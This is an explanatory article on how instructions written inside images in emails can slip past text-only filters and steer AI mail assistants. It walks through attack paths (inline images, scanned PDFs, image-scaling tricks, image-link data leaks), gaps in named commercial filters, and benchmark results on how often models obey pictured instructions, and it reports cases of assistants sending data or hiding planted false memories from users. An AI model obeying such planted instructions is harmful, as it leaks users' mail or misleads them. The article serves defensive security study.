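# Image-borne instructions that evade text-based filters in AI mail assistants

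## Mail assistants and instructions planted in messages

A mail assistant is an AI system that reads a user's messages to summarise, search, sort or act on them, or to draft new ones. The models behind current assistants can usually process pictures as well as text, and a picture can contain written instructions. The assistant may follow those instructions even when the user wanted something else, and software that screens only the incoming text does not inspect the picture. This is a form of prompt injection, a security problem in which outside content diverts a language model from the task its user or developer set.

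Mail assistants differ in how much they do. *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (Barnes, 2026) describes how Gmail combines information from many threads to answer a question about, say, the state of a contract, and drafts messages from the user's past mail, chats and files. Copilot can review and prioritize messages as they arrive, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*, so a stranger's message can reach the model before the user has opened it. *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026) explains that Copilot also drafts and sends mail from a chat window and answers meeting invitations according to the user's standing preferences. Anthropic's model Claude can search a Gmail account, open attachments, and send or forward mail. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* states that Claude by default asks for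 approval before sending or forwarding, except in Auto mode, where an automated check replaces the user's approval. Anthropic warns that this check can miss risky actions.

AI mail assistants take in messages from people the user has never met, who need only the user's address. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, group email senders with web page authors and collaborators on shared documents as people who can plant an instruction that an assistant later takes in. Spam filters stop some of these messages but let others through. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers a message that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The message carried hidden text for AI assistants and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation.

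### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in content a model processes for its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden instructions for a recruiter's AI system to approve the application. Usage varies a little, and Zhang and colleagues call an injection "direct" when the user supplies the document, even if it is a forwarded email from somebody else. For mail, it is more useful to classify injections by who wrote the instruction, since a user who forwards the message is as much a victim as one who only receives it.

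Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which engineers fixed with parameterised queries. The database receives the command and the outside data separately, and can never execute the data. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token (a small unit of text) from the tokens before it. Nothing in that operation distinguishes a command from a quotation. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf.

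Developers try to distinguish trusted from untrusted content by putting delimiters around outside content or labeling each stretch of text with a role such as "user" or "tool". According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these are useful engineering practices but fall short of a hard security boundary. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the difficulty to trusted and untrusted content arriving in a single stream of tokens, and notes that persistent attackers have consistently got around delimiters.

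Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models internally distinguish between roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activations. Because the wording never changed, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with correct labels and 83% with no labels. The score was still 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's, so it depended on style and hardly on the label. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most.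 These experiments explain why labels are weak, but because they used only text, they do not show how much authority a model gives to writing in an image.

Even without this boundary, models can resist planted instructions, though some do so far better than others. Zhang and colleagues ran fixed text injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents doing office, banking and travel tasks. The injections never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but they succeeded in 0.8% of trials against GPT-5.5 and 90% against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. None of these models offers the database's guarantee, and a determined attacker can do more than tests with fixed injections show.

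### The parts of the system

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text or tool calls. It converts an image into numerical representations and processes them alongside the text, so writing in the image can affect the output without ever being machine-readable text. Zhang and colleagues gave six VLMs a single harmless instruction, sometimes typed and sometimes written in an image, and all six followed it almost every time in either form. The test included no competing request from a user, so it shows little more than that the models can follow instructions in images. An image-borne instruction is an indirect prompt injection carried in the pixels of an image. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, describes instructions hidden in an image that accompanies benign text.

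The model in a mail assistant has no direct access to the mailbox. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to software. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a layer of ordinary software between the model and the mail service carries out these calls. Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists the calls available to Claude, including "get_message", "forward", "send_message" and "trash_message". Google offers a server through which other companies' agents can also read, send and forward Gmail messages.

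A text filter is a classifier or rule set that screens the machine-readable text of a message before the model reads it. Simple filters look for known phrases. David C distrusts this approach because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Better filters classify the text as a whole or flag text that is statistically unusual. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that the filters in practical use examine only text, not the pixels of an accompanying image.

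Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the writing in an image into machine-readable text, which a text filter can then screen. Unlike a vision-language model (VLM), it only transcribes, so an instruction in the image cannot make it send anything.

A guard model is a separate model that judges whether content contains an injected instruction. Depending on its design, it may take text, images or both. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say such detectors make attacks harder because the attacker must deceive two models, but they stress that detection remains heuristic and cannot catch every attack.

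The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the model follows the planted instruction. Researchers define success differently, sometimes within one study, so the same ASR can mean different things. On one of their two benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues count any executable call to the targeted function as a success, whatever the details of the call, so a payment to the wrong account would count. On the other, AgentDojo, they apply the benchmark's own strict criterion. Wu and colleagues count a mail theft only when the private message arrives in the attacker's inbox.

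### A newsletter with a picture

Suppose a sailing club emails a monthly newsletter. The text gives the dates of the spring races and a reminder about mooring fees. A picture of a poster appears below the text, and the writing on the poster includes a request that any AI assistant summarising the newsletter end its summary with the line "Harbour edition". The recipient asks a mail assistant only for a summary.

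A club that sends a message knows its full contents but almost nothing about what happens next, because the mail assistant's summary appears on the recipient's screen and no copy goes back to the club.

The text filter receives the subject line, the paragraphs about races and fees, and perhaps the picture's file name. None of this text contains an instruction, so the filter lets the message through.

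The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the recipient's request, the newsletter's text and the picture. It may leave the poster's request out of the summary, or it may mention the request as part of the newsletter's contents, which is a good answer to the recipient. The injection succeeds only if the model ends the summary with "Harbour edition".

A recipient who opens the newsletter can read the poster and will probably find the request strange, but one who reads only the summary sees a stray closing line with no sign of where it came from. The text in this example is visible to people, and the filter misses it only because it is in a picture.

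Asking an assistant to add a marker line is a convenient test because the line is harmless and easy to check, but it is also an easy request for a model to comply with. Wu and colleagues point out that safety training and the system prompt both make a model more likely to refuse an openly harmful request, such as sending private mail to an outsider. An assistant that adds the marker can be steered by text in an image, but it might still refuse to forward a bank statement.

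### Incoming images and outgoing image links

Reports about images and AI assistants often confuse two roles that an image can play. The poster in the newsletter is an incoming image, which arrives with the message and carries an instruction to the model. With an outgoing image link, the assistant writes a web address for an image into its answer and includes some of the user's data in the address. When the user's software tries to load the image, the data reaches whoever runs the server. The image may be invisible or blank, since the request alone sends the data.

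*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a data leak in the ChatGPT app for Mac. An instruction in an untrusted document or website entered the app's long-term memory, after which ChatGPT sent the user's conversations to an outside server through the address of an invisible image. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also leaked data through an image link, and in both cases the planted instruction was text.

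The two call for different defences. Blocking images from unknown servers stops the outgoing leak, but not an instruction in a picture attached to the message. Inspecting incoming pictures would not have stopped an instruction that arrived as text. An attacker could combine the two by sending a picture that contains an instruction to produce an outgoing link, but the subject here is the incoming image.

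### What the attacker controls

Wu and colleagues assume a remote attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send messages to it. The attacker has not broken into the victim's device, account or mail server. They describe the material from which an assistant chooses its next action as a set of four things, in simplified notation:

*C* = ⟨*P*, *I*, *M*, *Ω*⟩

*P* is the system prompt, *I* is the user's request, *M* is the mail content the model receives (bodies, headers and attachments), and *Ω* is the set of available tools. The attacker can write part of *M* but cannot change anything else. In the newsletter example, the poster is part of *M*. The club cannot make the recipient ask for a summary, though it can reasonably guess that somebody will. It also cannot give the assistant a tool for sending mail, so the assistant's permissions limit the damage.

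Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list text, images, attachments and calendar invitations among the things an attacker can send. They do not treat the user as a possible attacker, because the assistant has only the user's own privileges and the user gains nothing by tricking it.

It is harder to decide how much practice to assume the attacker has. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see the model's internals and knows nothing about the tools, but can send unlimited trial queries. That is realistic for a commercial product, because anyone can open an account with the same assistant and send it test messages. An adaptive attacker does this, trying several versions and keeping what works against that system.

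### From a distorted summary to an unauthorised message

The mildest harm is a misleading summary. Kovacs, in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*, reports a demonstration in which the researcher Marco Figueroa used text invisible to the recipient to make Gemini's summary end with a false warning that the user's password had been stolen and a phone number to call. Google told Kovacs that it had seen no evidence of attackers using the method. The message Barracuda analysed in 2026 came from a real phishing campaign, and its hidden text could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. A misleading summary does no damage until someone acts on it, but people act on summaries because they trust the assistant more than a stranger's email.

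The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) covers a study in which a single email made an assistant store a false fact about its user, conceal this from the user, and rely on the fact in a later session. In one case, the false fact was a higher limit on the user's daily payments. When the assistant was working in the background, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of runs against the open-source agent OpenClaw on GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The runs began with the email already in the inbox, so the figures don't account for spam filtering.

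Tool calls allow an assistant to cause harm outside the conversation. Wu and colleagues describe assistants that delete important mail or fill the drafts folder with junk, which disrupts only one mailbox. An unauthorised message is worse because nobody can reliably recall it. It may disclose private mail to the attacker, or make a fraudulent request to the user's colleagues from an address they have good reason to trust.

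These cases all used text. An image would change how the instruction arrives and perhaps how often the model obeys it, but the damage would still depend on what the assistant is allowed to do without the user's approval. Of the 63 mail applications that Wu and colleagues examined, 57 ran fully automated workflows without asking the user to confirm individual actions. The other six required consent for sensitive operations but were still vulnerable to misleading summaries, which can be produced without any tool that changes the mailbox.

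## How an image reaches the model without passing the text filter

The sailing club's newsletter looks like a single page on the recipient's screen, but the club's mail program sent it as several parts, each labeled with its type, following a standard called MIME. The paragraphs about races and mooring fees are one part and the poster is another. Many mail programs also send the text twice, once as plain text and once as HTML (the markup language of web pages), and the recipient's program chooses which version to display.

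### What each part gives the filter and the model

An image path is a route by which an image in a message can reach the model. The table compares what a text filter and a VLM get from each part of a message. The last column uses "may" because the assistant's developer decides which parts to pass on and in what form.

| Part of the message | What a text filter receives | What a VLM may receive |
|---|---|---|
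| Plain-text part | All the wording | The same wording, as text |
| HTML part | The wording and the markup, including text the recipient cannot see | The wording as text, or a picture of the page if the assistant renders it |
| Inline image | The file name and any alternative text the sender wrote | The picture |
| Remotely loaded image | A web address and any alternative text | Nothing, or whatever picture the server returns when the assistant fetches it |
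| Image attachment | The file name, type and size | The picture, if the assistant opens attachments |
| Scanned PDF | The file name, plus the text layer if the file has one | Pictures of the pages |
| Picture inside an office document | The document's typed text and captions | The picture, if the assistant extracts it or renders the page |
| Screenshot of the rendered message | Nothing | Everything visible on the screen, as pixels |

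When an image is loaded remotely, the message contains only its address, and the sender's server can return different pictures at different times. A filter that fetches the picture on delivery may therefore inspect a different picture from the one the assistant fetches later. Storing the copy that the filter fetched and giving it to the model avoids this problem.

A filter can appear to have checked a scanned PDF while missing text in the page image. Many scanners add a layer of machine-readable text behind the image so that people can search the document, and the filter may read only this layer. But the sender supplies both the layer and the image, and the file format doesn't require them to match.

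Some agents operate a mail program through its window, as a person would, using screenshots to read the screen. Even the typed paragraphs of the newsletter reach these agents as pixels. A text filter can still help if it has separate access to the mailbox and screens the message before the agent takes a screenshot of it.

### From image file to model input

Suppose the assistant does pass the poster on. In the raw message, the picture is a long string of letters and digits in Base64, an encoding that lets mail systems carry any file as text. A filter that scans the raw message gets this string, which represents compressed image data and not the poster's words. Some filters do not even decode Base64. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, this is true of Model Armor, a service that screens the inputs and outputs of language models.

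The assistant's software turns the string back into an image file and decompresses the file into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue levels. If the file is an animation or a document with several pages, the software also has to choose which frames or pages to use. It might take only the first frame of an animation, or stop after a set number of pages in a long PDF.

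Next, the software usually shrinks large pictures to save computation, which affects whether the model can read the writing in them. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at Cisco rendered 1,000 harmful prompts as images of 1024 by 1024 pixels in twelve font sizes and gave them to four VLMs. The models complied with few of the prompts at 6 pixels. Compliance rose steeply up to 10 pixels and then levelled off, and the team puts the threshold for reliable reading at about 8 to 10 pixels. The study tested requests for harmful content, but legibility should matter in much the same way for instructions planted in mail. If the software reduces a scanned letter from 3,000 pixels wide to 1,000, characters 24 pixels high become 8 pixels high. The same letter could therefore be legible to one assistant but not to another.

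In a common design, the model then divides the picture into square patches. A picture of height *H* and width *W*, with patches *P* pixels on a side, gives

*N* = (*H* / *P*) × (*W* / *P*)

patches. At 1024 by 1024 pixels and a patch size of 16, that is 4,096 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A patch of that size covers one or two small letters. An encoder converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and mixes in information from the other patches, so that the vectors come to represent words and objects and not just strokes. A further layer converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for its text tokens, and the model processes them together with the user's request and the rest of the message.

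Designs differ in patch size and in how many patches they merge to save computation, but none produces the poster's words as a string of characters.

### Why better text classification does not help

A text filter scores only a message's machine-readable text, so its score doesn't reflect words that appear only in a picture. Two newsletters with the same text and different poster images get the same score, whatever instructions the posters contain. A larger classifier or more training data may change the scores, but they will still depend only on the text. The developer has to give the filter information from the pictures, either by extracting their words with OCR or by using a filter that accepts images.

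What a filter can check also depends on where it runs. A filter on the mail server can scan the whole message, including attachments, but it runs before the assistant has fetched remote pictures or rendered any pages. A filter between the mailbox and the model can check each result that a tool returns. Mail tools commonly return the body of a message first and an attachment only on request, so a filter that checks only the first result misses the attachment. A filter on the final request to the model is best placed, because that request contains exactly what the model will process.

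Existing products do not always support this last arrangement. According to Google Cloud, Model Armor does not accept text and a picture in the same request, so a developer has to separate them first. Bifrost, a gateway that passes requests from applications to models, sends each picture to Model Armor on its own. The filter then checks the poster without the newsletter around it. This probably works well enough for a poster with a blatant command, but less well for one whose meaning depends on the rest of the message.

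### When the scanner and the model receive different pictures

Checking images is only useful if the filter checks the version that the model receives. The two versions can differ if the filter checks one frame of an animation and the model receives several, or if a remote server returns a new image after the check. Resizing can also make them differ, even though a small copy of a photograph normally resembles the original.

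An image can look harmless at full size but contain a legible instruction after the system shrinks it. Trail of Bits, a security company, demonstrated this in August 2025 in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. When a user uploaded one such image to Google's command-line tool Gemini CLI, the tool sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an outside email address. It acted through Zapier, a service that connects applications, in a default configuration that approved every tool call without asking the user.

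Trail of Bits also demonstrated the resizing problem on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI agent Genspark. None of these is a mail assistant, and the results apply to the products as they were when tested. The company believes the weakness extends well beyond the systems it tested. A mail assistant that shrinks incoming pictures performs the same step, and strangers can send it pictures, whereas in the Gemini CLI case the user had to upload the picture.

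Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture to the user but sent the model a smaller version, so even a careful look before pressing the button would not have shown the user what the model received.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. It advises against looking for a safer scaling algorithm, because the problem is not confined to the common ones. If a system must transform a picture, the company recommends showing the user a preview of the result. A mail assistant cannot control the size of the pictures strangers send, so it would have to withhold oversized ones from the model, and a preview does little good when the assistant sorts mail overnight. The company considers the strongest measure to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can start a sensitive tool call.

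A filter that checks only the original image can pass a picture whose smaller version contains an instruction. The check should therefore run after resizing, on the same pixels that go to the model.

### Image spam, twenty years earlier

In the mid-2000s, long before AI mail assistants existed, spammers began to evade text-based filters by putting their advertisements into images, often with irrelevant or random words in the message body to confuse statistical filters. In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) found attached images in 4% of about 21,000 spam messages sent to their own mailboxes between October 2004 and August 2005, and in 25% of the spam that arrived between April and August 2006.

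Fumera and colleagues also measured how much reading the words in pictures improves spam detection. They trained a text classifier on subject lines and message bodies and limited false alarms (legitimate messages marked as spam) to at most 1%. Its largest version missed 36.9% of the spam messages with pictures. It missed 25.3% when they added the words that OCR software had extracted from the pictures, and 19.0% when they used only the extracted words for these messages. The text-only classifier still caught most of these messages because many also contained typed text that identified them as spam. The legitimate mail in the experiment had no pictures, so the test could not measure how often harmless text in a picture would cause a false alarm.

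Wang, Josephson and colleagues report in *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* that image spam grew from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006. Filters had started to use OCR and to compare pictures with known spam using hashes, short codes computed from a file. Spammers quickly responded by distorting the writing so that OCR failed and varying each copy slightly so that no two hashes matched. Some used animations, which made it harder for a filter to find the frame with the real content. Other researchers tried classifying pictures by visual features such as text regions and banners. One of these systems caught about 81% of image spam with 1% false alarms, a rate Wang and colleagues considered far too high for practical use.

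Their own method looked for near-copies of pictures that other methods had already identified as spam. It kept false alarms below 0.001% on ten million ordinary pictures. But it depends on bulk mailing, because a near-copy exists only if the sender has sent many similar pictures, and an image-borne instruction may go to a single mailbox. Spammers were also limited in how far they could distort a picture because people had to be able to read it, whereas an image-borne instruction only has to be legible to a model.

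### What text filters achieve on text

Attackers would have less reason to use images if text filters caught nearly every typed instruction. The best evidence on mail comes from a public contest run by Microsoft and several research institutes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes the contest's simulated mail assistant, which could read messages and send mail. Participants wrote the subject and body of a text-only email and tried to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. The simulated user asked only for a summary or an answer to a question. At the hardest level, participants also had to extract a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

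The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. They were adaptive attackers who knew which defence they faced and how it worked in general, could try as often as they liked, and learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded.

The organisers used three kinds of detector. One was Microsoft's commercial text classifier, Prompt Shield. Another, TaskTracker, compares a language model's internal activations before and after it reads the mail, checking for signs that its task has changed. The third was a language model prompted to judge whether an email contained an injection. A fourth defence, spotlighting, marks the emails with special formatting and tells the model to ignore instructions inside the marked text. Some levels combined all four.

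The table gives the share of working attacks that each detector caught. An attack counts as working if it made the assistant call the sending tool, whether or not a detector flagged it. The ranges cover different versions of the same detector. The last column is the average number of failed attempts in phase 1 before a team's first success, counting only teams that succeeded.

| Detector | Caught in phase 1 | Caught in phase 2 | Failed attempts before first success |
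|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 506 |

The classifier missed about a third of the working attacks in the first phase and more than half in the second, when the organisers also blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute its weakness to how closely many successful attacks resemble ordinary mail, which is full of instructions such as a colleague's request to send a confirmation. Combining defences helped a great deal, and in phase 2 no submission against GPT-4o-mini got past all of them together.

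Even so, under 1% of submissions in phase 1, roughly 3,000 of about 371,000, evaded the detectors and produced the correct tool call. The contest used two models that are now old, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, but attacks also worked on later models. Contest attacks that the organisers replayed unchanged triggered an unauthorised tool call in 47% of trials with GPT-5 mini and 22.8% with GPT-5. Of 500 new attacks that GPT-5.4 wrote from a catalogue of the contestants' techniques, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

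The phase 1 results also suggest why an attacker might prefer a picture even though typed attacks often get through. About 4% of the submissions that no detector flagged made the assistant call the sending tool, compared with about 19% of flagged submissions. Participants had to choose between wording that worked on the model and wording that escaped the detector. If the only detector reads text, an attacker can avoid that choice by putting the instruction in a picture, worded as plainly as necessary. The contest did not test this, and the advantage would be smaller if models followed instructions in pictures less readily than instructions in text.

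### Which assistants read pictures

Some vendors document image handling in more detail than others, and Microsoft is fairly specific about Copilot Chat. According to Microsoft's *Now smarter with visuals* (2026), Copilot Chat can interpret charts, diagrams and screenshots inside Word documents, PowerPoint presentations and PDFs. Microsoft listed the feature as launched for desktop by late August 2026. Copilot Chat can also use files attached to an email. Microsoft's *Email attachment summarization (Classic Attachments)* (2025) lists the supported types as Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF, text, JSON and XML, with no image formats.

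Microsoft does not explain whether the two features work together. If they do, a poster pasted into an attached Word file could reach the model, even though the same poster attached as a JPEG would not. A defender who blocks or scans only image files would then miss the poster in the Word file.

Microsoft also plans to improve Copilot Chat's search of scanned PDFs among the files a user is working on, with release planned for October 2026 (*Copilot Chat can now better match search results from Scanned PDFs*, 2026). The announcement does not specify whether the feature uses OCR, whose output a text filter could screen, or a model that reads the page images directly.

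The vendors do not state in their help pages whether the model receives pictures in the body of a message, like the club's poster. Microsoft does not state in its FAQ on Copilot in Outlook whether summaries or automatic prioritising take inline images into account. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* explains how to get summaries, suggested replies and answers from earlier mail, but does not mention pictures in received messages. The pictures may still reach the model, so a buyer who needs to know will have to ask the vendor or test the product.

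### Which commercial filters inspect pictures

The large cloud companies all sell filters against injected instructions, but the filters differ a good deal in how they treat pictures.

| Filter | Pictures | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model Armor, called directly | Screened | JPEG, PNG and BMP up to 4 MB, one per request; no pictures inside files |
| Model Armor within Gemini Enterprise | Not screened | Covers text and documents, but not the pictures in the documents |
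| Model Armor within other Google Cloud services | Not screened | Text only |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Screened if the developer turns this on | PNG and JPEG up to 4 MB; first 100 words in a picture |
| Azure Prompt Shields | Documentation describes text only | 10,000 characters |

Whether Google's Model Armor checks images depends on how a developer connects it. When an application calls it directly, it screens images and the text in them for threats in Google's US and EU multi-regions. Most customers would find it easier to use the built-in connections to other Google products, but Google Cloud states that these screen only text, except for Gemini Enterprise, where they also screen documents. Two companies could therefore both truthfully report that Model Armor protects their assistant, even if only one of them checks images. When called directly, Model Armor only reports what it finds.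 If the application sends an image to a region without image screening, the reply contains a failure code, and the application's own code determines whether the image still goes to the model.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, extended its filter to images in March 2025. The filter's categories include hate, violence and prompt attacks, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025). Image checking is currently off by default, and detection of prompt attacks in images is available in only four regions, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. The page's sample configuration applies the hate, insult, sexual and violence filters to text and images but the prompt-attack filter only to text, so a developer who copied it would not have images checked for injected instructions.

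The 100-word limit is a problem for mail. A poster may have fewer words, but a scanned letter or a screenshot of a message easily has more, and an instruction past the limit would go unchecked.

AWS also requires developers to mark the part of the input that the filter should examine. *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that if the marks are missing from calls that run a model directly, the filter does not check for prompt attacks. AWS consistently describes the attacks as coming from users, and its examples mark the user's words. In a mail assistant the user is the victim, so a developer who followed the examples literally would mark the request for a summary and leave the newsletter unmarked.

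Microsoft's Prompt Shields, the product line behind the classifier in the contest, is aimed more directly at this situation. Its documentation, *Prompt Shields*, names emails as an entry point for attacks by third parties but does not mention pictures. *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes Prompt Shields as scanning text and gives its limits in characters. Azure has a separate tool for pictures, which looks for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, none of which appear in the club's poster. A company could run both tools and still let the instruction through, while its records showed that software had scanned every picture.

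### Five conditions in a row

For an image-borne instruction to do harm, five things have to happen in turn:

1. The image arrives: the message gets past the spam filter, and the assistant passes the picture to the model.
2. No filter flags it.
3. The model can read the writing in the version it receives.
4. The model obeys the writing instead of treating it as part of the message.
5. The assistant's permissions allow the action.

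The chance that a single message succeeds is the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

where each factor is the chance of meeting one condition given that the attack has met all the earlier ones.

The contest gives rough figures for typed instructions. In phase 1, the assistant retrieved about 98% of the attack emails, the detectors missed half of those, and 1.7% of the missed ones produced the correct tool call, for an overall success rate of 0.8%. The 1.7% covers both reading the instructions and obeying them. The assistant could send mail without approval, so permission never blocked an attack. If nobody had acted on the detectors' warnings, about 24,400 submissions, or 6.6%, would have succeeded. The detectors therefore reduced successful attacks by roughly a factor of eight, although participants would have written different attacks if there had been no detectors to evade.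 Putting the instructions in an image removes whatever part of that protection depends on reading text.

Even when *P* is small, an attacker who keeps sending messages can still succeed. If each message has a 0.8% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 55% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, though. An attacker who learns from failures raises that chance, while a run of strange messages may get the sender blocked.

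Because the factors multiply, a defender can stop the attack by reducing any one of them to zero. Removing the assistant's tool for sending mail stops an attack that forwards a bank statement, but not one that adds the words "Harbour edition" to the end of a summary.

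## When models obey writing in images

An image that gets past the text filter does harm only if the model reads the writing in it and obeys. Most models obey an instruction less often when it appears in an image than when it is typed. This difference, for the same model and the same instruction, is called the modality gap, and it determines how much an attacker gains or loses by moving an instruction from the body of an email into an image.

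### Typed and pictured instructions in conflict

Zhang and colleagues first measured the gap without any attack. Their six models had followed a single harmless instruction almost every time, whether it was typed or shown in an image, so the team gave each model two incompatible instructions. One might ask for a reply in French and the other in German. The team typed one instruction and put the other in an image, then swapped them and varied their order. With 21 pairs and five repetitions, each model received 420 queries.

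All six models followed the typed instruction more often than the one in the image, about twice as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 times as often for Kimi-K2.6. In 420 queries, a ratio of 300 means that Kimi followed the image roughly once, so the ratio shows a near-total preference for typed text but is imprecise.

Both instructions in this test came from the user, and neither was out of place. A model has less reason to follow the poster in the newsletter, because someone other than the user wrote it.

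### Planted instructions on ten models

Zhang and colleagues then planted instructions in outside content and tested ten models. In their own benchmark, DirectInject, the user supplies an article, a piece of code, a CV or an email and asks for a summary and answers to three factual questions. The middle of the document contains an instruction to make an unrelated tool call, such as transferring money or sending a message. The team also used AgentDojo, where the instruction is in the result of a tool call. They ran seven fixed attacks on each benchmark, presenting the same content once as text and once as an image of black type on a white page.

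Putting instructions in an image instead of typing them never raised the attack success rate (ASR). On DirectInject, five of the ten models had an image ASR of 0%, including GPT-5.4 mini, which had an ASR of 75% with typed instructions. Four others still obeyed often, with image ASRs from 46% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 64% for Grok 4.3. Those rates are still unsafe, though well below the 96% or more that all four reached with typed instructions.

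Fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, so the team also used adaptive attackers. One was a program that tuned attacks by reinforcement learning, and another was a language model that proposed attacks and revised them based on the results. Seven human experts spent 144 hours on the same problem. The researchers pooled everything these attackers found and replayed it against six models in both forms, counting a task as compromised if any attack in the pool worked.

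| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, image | Adaptive attacks, text | Adaptive attacks, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

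All these figures come from AgentDojo. The fixed attacks cover 130 combinations of task and goal in four work settings, while the adaptive ones cover about 45 in banking, so text and image results can be compared fairly only under the same kind of attack.

Under adaptive attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 has the largest gap between typed instructions and instructions in images. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the gap is about one banking task, which is too small to be reliable. These two models resist typed instructions fairly well, and an attacker limited to images does almost as well as one who can type. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite has a wide gap under fixed attacks and almost none under adaptive ones.

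An attacker can also develop attacks as images from the start, and how much this helps depends on the model. On DirectInject, attacks that the reinforcement-learning program had tuned as text worked on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 14.3% of trials when converted to images, while attacks tuned as images worked in 56.1%. Neither kind worked against Claude Haiku 4.5. The language-model attacker sometimes showed the opposite pattern. In AgentDojo, its image attacks on GPT-5.4 mini succeeded more often when it had developed them as text (21.3%) than when it had developed them as images (4.0%). Testing only one of these methods can therefore miss an attack that works.

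The system prompt also affects whether these attacks succeed. For the AgentDojo runs, the team told Claude Haiku 4.5 that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Under the default prompt, none of the reported attacks succeeded, and the model often deferred vague financial requests. Developers of mail assistants that run unattended have a reason to write a similar prompt.

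In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), Chen, Tsai and colleagues used automated search to raise the rate of unauthorised tool calls through images to at least 47% on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put the image in the user's own message and expect lower rates when it arrives as the result of a tool call. A mail assistant could receive images either way, so developers should check which one their product uses.

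### Training as the likely cause

Zhang and colleagues trace the gap to how developers train models. A base model has learned mainly to continue text. Developers then teach it to follow instructions, in a stage called instruction tuning, using examples that are nearly all typed. Pictures appear in training as things to describe or answer questions about, so such a model would tend to act on typed commands and describe pictured ones.

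The team compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the attack success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 2.4% to 69.0% for typed instructions, but only from 0% to 4.8% for pictured ones. For the small InternVL3.5-1B, the rate rose from 14.3% to 90.5% for typed instructions and stayed at 0% for pictured ones. InternVL3.5-38B fits the explanation less well, because its base version already obeyed half of the typed instructions and only 2.4% of the pictured ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that tuning may amplify an existing gap. They also call the comparison correlational, because the published versions differ in everything done after the base stage.

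In their other experiment, they turned 12,379 harmless prompts into images and trained three open-weight models to answer them, with no attacks among the examples. The ASR for instructions in images on DirectInject rose by 13 to 19 percentage points for all three models. The team did not train comparison models on the same prompts as text, so part of the increase may come from the models becoming more likely to follow instructions of any kind.

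If the explanation is right, the gap is a side effect and could shrink without anyone intending it. Vendors want models that can operate a computer from screenshots or follow a photographed form, and training for these skills teaches a model to act on the contents of images. A mail assistant that ignored the club's poster might obey it after a model upgrade.

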